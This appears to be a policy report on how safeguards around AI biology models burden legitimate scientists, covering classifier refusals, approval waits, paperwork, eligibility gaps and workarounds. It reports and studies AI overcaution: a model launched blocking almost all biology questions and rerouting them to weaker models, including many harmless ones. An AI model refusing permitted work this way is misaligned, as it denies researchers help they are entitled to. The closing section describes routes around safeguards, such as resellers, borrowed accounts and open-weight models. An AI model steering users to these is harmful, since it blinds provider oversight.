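Controls that slow down dangerous users also hinder honest scientists. A model may refuse their harmless questions. They may wait weeks for approval, spend time on paperwork, or have to let a company store their unpublished work. Others can't apply because they have no recognised institution or live in an unsupported country. Each problem should be measured separately because each has a different remedy. For example, a more accurate classifier doesn't help a scientist who isn't eligible for access.

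### Harmless questions that get blocked

OpenAI and Anthropic both admit to this cost. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. AI researchers soon objected that the model was sending biology and chemistry questions to an older model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

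On 7 August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier, and in the company's own tests this cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. This implies that Anthropic now considers most of the original blocking unnecessary. The figure doesn't show what share of all biology questions the classifier had blocked, or how many of the remaining blocks were mistakes. Some of them were, because Anthropic still has the classifier block a "safety margin" of questions that are very likely harmless.

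Patients, students and clinicians gained most from the change. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that professionals couldn't yet use it for biology research or drug development. Anthropic gave the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. Fable 5 would probably have declined to help with much of that work.

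Anthropic says the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. That is a fair defence of the launch, since a biologist whose questions went to an older model was no worse off than the day before. But it becomes less convincing as time passes, and in November biologists still had to work for a vetted organisation to use Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards.

Anthropic's results for that release give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2, the same model, scored 75.3%. The 0.7-point loss is small, but it is an average over many kinds of science. *BioTIER* found that wrong refusals cluster around dangerous topics, so a virology laboratory could lose far more than that.

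On protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and the cheaper Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. For this task at least, the safeguards hold back a scientist without approval more than having a weaker model does.

### Waiting for approval

Trusted access programmes for AI are too new to have much of a record on waiting times, but genetic databases have vetted scientists for almost twenty years. The best known are dbGaP, run by the US National Institutes of Health, and the European Genome-phenome Archive. Both hold genetic and health data from research participants. A scientist describes a project, the scientist's institution accepts the terms, and a data access committee decides whether to grant access.

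*Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* asked dbGaP users how long their first application took. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* describes the experience of a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz. *Population Data BC* and *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* give times for two services that share health data.

| Data | Time | What the figure covers |
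|---|---|---|
| dbGaP | Under 3 months for 37.5% of users, 3–4 months for another 37.5% | Application and receipt of data, as 80 users remembered it |
| Controlled cancer genomic data | 2–3 months on average, up to 6 in complicated cases | Application and approval |
| Population Data BC | 4–6 months on average | Request to access |
| Dementias Platform UK | Median 28 days, mean 40 | The committee's decision only |

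The dbGaP survey dates from 2014, so dbGaP may grant access faster now. The mean wait in the British figures is well above the median because some applicants wait much longer than most. The platform closes a request if the committee hasn't responded within 200 days, so a committee can in effect reject a project by never answering.

None of these waiting times shows how many applicants were refused. The dbGaP survey covered only people who had received data, so it leaves out anyone the committee rejected and anyone who gave up. Vetting therefore burdens researchers more than the waiting times suggest, by an unknown amount.

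The effect on research is also uncertain. Greenbaum and colleagues compared the controlled database of the International Cancer Genome Consortium with the open Personal Genome Project. *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World*, an account of the consortium's access office, objects that they counted people who viewed the website for the open project but authorised projects for the consortium. The access office had its own work to defend, but the objection is sound, because many people who view a website do no research with the data. A fairer comparison would count the publications from similar open and controlled datasets.

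A three-month wait for access matters more for an AI model than for a genetic dataset, which stays useful for years. OpenAI's general-purpose flagship overtook GPT-Rosalind-5.5 within five months, so a scientist who waited three months for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would have missed more than half the period in which it was the better model.

Committees are slow partly because of how they work. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a survey of committee members, 17% of committees received more than 100 requests a month. The full committee had to consider each request in 37% of cases, and 41% of committees required a unanimous decision. Of the members surveyed, 71% said the work was not explicitly part of their job description.

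A unanimity rule can hold up many sound applications. If each of five committee members independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound project, at least one will object to about 23% of sound projects, and a majority to only about 0.1%. But unanimity also catches more dangerous projects. If each member independently has a 50% chance of spotting one, a unanimity rule stops 97% of them and a majority rule stops half. That might justify unanimity for the riskiest models, but not for routine requests.

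*The governance structure for data access in the DIRECT consortium* describes a system in which a small executive group looked at every request, approved the straightforward ones immediately and passed the rest to a larger committee. DIRECT designed this system for its own partners. Most of an AI company's applicants will be strangers, so fewer applications would qualify for immediate approval. The system could still work well for renewals and for institutions that the company has already checked.

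### Paperwork and confidentiality

Completing the form can be the quickest part of requesting data. *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* reports that submitting a request to a service for clinical trial data took 30 to 60 minutes, not including the time spent writing the study protocol and other documents that the researchers had to attach.

Institutions add much more work. At Santa Cruz, university lawyers reviewed the agreements for cancer data. Most agreements lasted one year, and scientists then had to submit a progress report and apply for renewal. One request to a Canadian partner took over six months and needed approval from Canada's Finance Ministry. Even scientists applying to the same database faced quite different amounts of work. Of the 80 dbGaP users, 43 had gone through a full or expedited ethics review, while 28 worked at institutions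 that waived the review or didn't require one.

The governance and security controls that OpenAI requires for GPT-Rosalind could have a similarly uneven effect. A large drug company already employs people to run such controls, while a six-person laboratory might have to set them all up to apply.

Loss of confidentiality is harder to measure, because a scientist who withholds an unpublished idea from a model leaves no record of doing so. Anthropic let some security customers use Mythos 5.2 without the usual 30-day retention while its customer-held storage was unavailable, but it announced no such exception for life scientists.

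Identity checks collect a different kind of sensitive data. A policy change in June allowed Anthropic to store a consumer's identity document, photograph or facial measurements, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. The change excluded business accounts, so it mainly affects scientists who pay for Claude themselves.

### Who still cannot apply

OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind in stages over six months.

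| Date in 2026 | Who could newly apply | Who was still left out |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Qualified enterprise customers in the United States | Organisations abroad and most academic laboratories |
| 29 May | Teams working on biodefence, including academic and non-profit ones | Academic teams in other fields |
| 3 June | Eligible organisations in other countries | Organisations that failed the review, and people without one |
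| 11 September | No new group, but the preview ended and access continued worldwide | The same |
| 15 October | Verified laboratories at US universities, under a free plan | Universities abroad, for the free plan |

The biodefence route was unusually open. Small and medium-sized teams could apply, and OpenAI covered the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) reports that the drug maker Novo Nordisk joined when access widened in June.

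Independent scientists can't get access because OpenAI reviews only organisations. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind*, even API access requires an eligibility review and organisational approval. A university laboratory in Kenya could apply as an organisation, but it would have to pay, since OpenAI began charging on 5 October. Scientists in countries where OpenAI offers no service can't apply. However, from the start OpenAI gave everyone a free research plugin that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, so excluded scientists still have some help.

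Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program also serves vetted organisations. Anthropic says its separate subscription offer for scientists excludes companies and contract research organisations, but they can still buy a standard plan. Any researcher may apply for free credits of up to $50,000 per project. Anthropic's rules make its decision to reject a project "final and binding" and let it disqualify any application at its sole discretion.

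Scientists also miss out because places are limited, not only because of security controls. In July OpenAI offered academics free access to its general models and received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 people. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), a lottery would fill the first 10,000 places. If all 65,000 people were eligible, each had about a 15% chance. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced 50,000 more grants, first come, first served. This is quicker to run than a lottery, but it favours scientists who are free to apply on the first day.

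### The argument over gatekeeping

The oldest objection to gatekeeping is that science depends on people checking each other's work. If a laboratory designs a protein with a restricted model, a critic without access can test the protein but can't repeat the design process.

Supporters of narrow restrictions reply that such limits would leave most of science open. In February more than 100 researchers endorsed a plan in the journal *Science* to limit access to a small amount of new and sensitive pathogen data, Newsmax reported. They pointed out that scientists already accept similar rules for private health records. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the paper, said that "legitimate researchers should have access" but that nobody should post such data where others can download it anonymously.

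Researchers do obtain controlled health data and publish with it, so vetting is compatible with research. But they often wait months for access, and Pannu's group would need to approve requests faster if it wants researchers to accept the same system for pathogen data. The argument for the narrow restrictions proposed in *Science* doesn't justify a classifier that blocks almost all biology, as Fable 5's did at launch.

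Restricting access may also concentrate power in a few companies and countries. OpenAI says the benefits of advanced AI should not go mainly to "a few companies and well-resourced labs", yet GPT-Rosalind's first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Wider eligibility and free academic places have since weakened this objection, but these changes mostly help Americans.

Anthropic has a more direct conflict of interest. It has built its own biology laboratory, plans to run drug programmes, and has the chief executive of Novartis on its board, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. It could therefore have to decide whether a competitor may use its best biology model. Anthropic says that the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery and that it wants to work on diseases other companies neglect. There is no sign that it has refused a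 rival, but a rival could challenge a refusal more easily if an outside body heard appeals.

The most serious objection is that waiting for approval could delay the response to outbreaks in poorer countries. If cases double every two weeks, they quadruple during a 28-day wait and grow more than 80-fold in three months. In practice, other measures would slow the outbreak, and the delay would cause more deaths only if the model could have helped. The example is hypothetical and doesn't describe an actual outbreak response that approval times delayed.

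The *Science* paper asks governments to ensure that restrictions don't exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift data restrictions during a major outbreak, but someone must first recognise the outbreak and decide to lift them. It would be safer to approve public health laboratories in advance, including those in countries with few recognised research institutions. Providers could then test the accounts before anyone urgently needs them.

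### When friction weakens security

Excessive friction can also make the controls less effective. A scientist who is tired of waiting may borrow an approved colleague's account. The provider then sees two people's questions under one name, so it can't easily compare them with a declared project and may investigate the wrong person. If the scientist switches to an open-weight model, the provider sees none of the questions. Honest scientists who buy access from a reseller help keep it in business, and their ordinary questions hide other customers' dangerous ones.

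Some of this has happened, but the evidence that friction caused it is uneven. The molecular biologist whose diagnostic question Opus 5.5 refused got answers from open-weight models. However, one person's test doesn't show how often scientists switch permanently.

The reseller in Anthropic's chikungunya case is stronger evidence. If some of its scientific customers were doing legitimate work, the country rules led honest scientists to use a channel where Anthropic could see very little. But those scientists had no permitted way to use Claude, so the case doesn't show what approved users do when a classifier annoys them.

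Account sharing also happens, as the UK Biobank case shows, but the charity didn't find that slow approval was the reason. Delays could plausibly drive honest scientists to share accounts, but that is still a prediction.

An independent researcher could use OpenAI's lottery to study cheaply whether people who are denied access turn to workarounds. Chance decided which eligible applicants got the first 10,000 places, so the winners and losers should otherwise be similar. The researcher could survey both groups anonymously about whether they had borrowed an account, paid a reseller or used an open-weight model in the following months. The lottery was for general models, and the losers could still buy a subscription, so the results would probably understate how often biologists use workarounds when they can't get a restricted model at any price.
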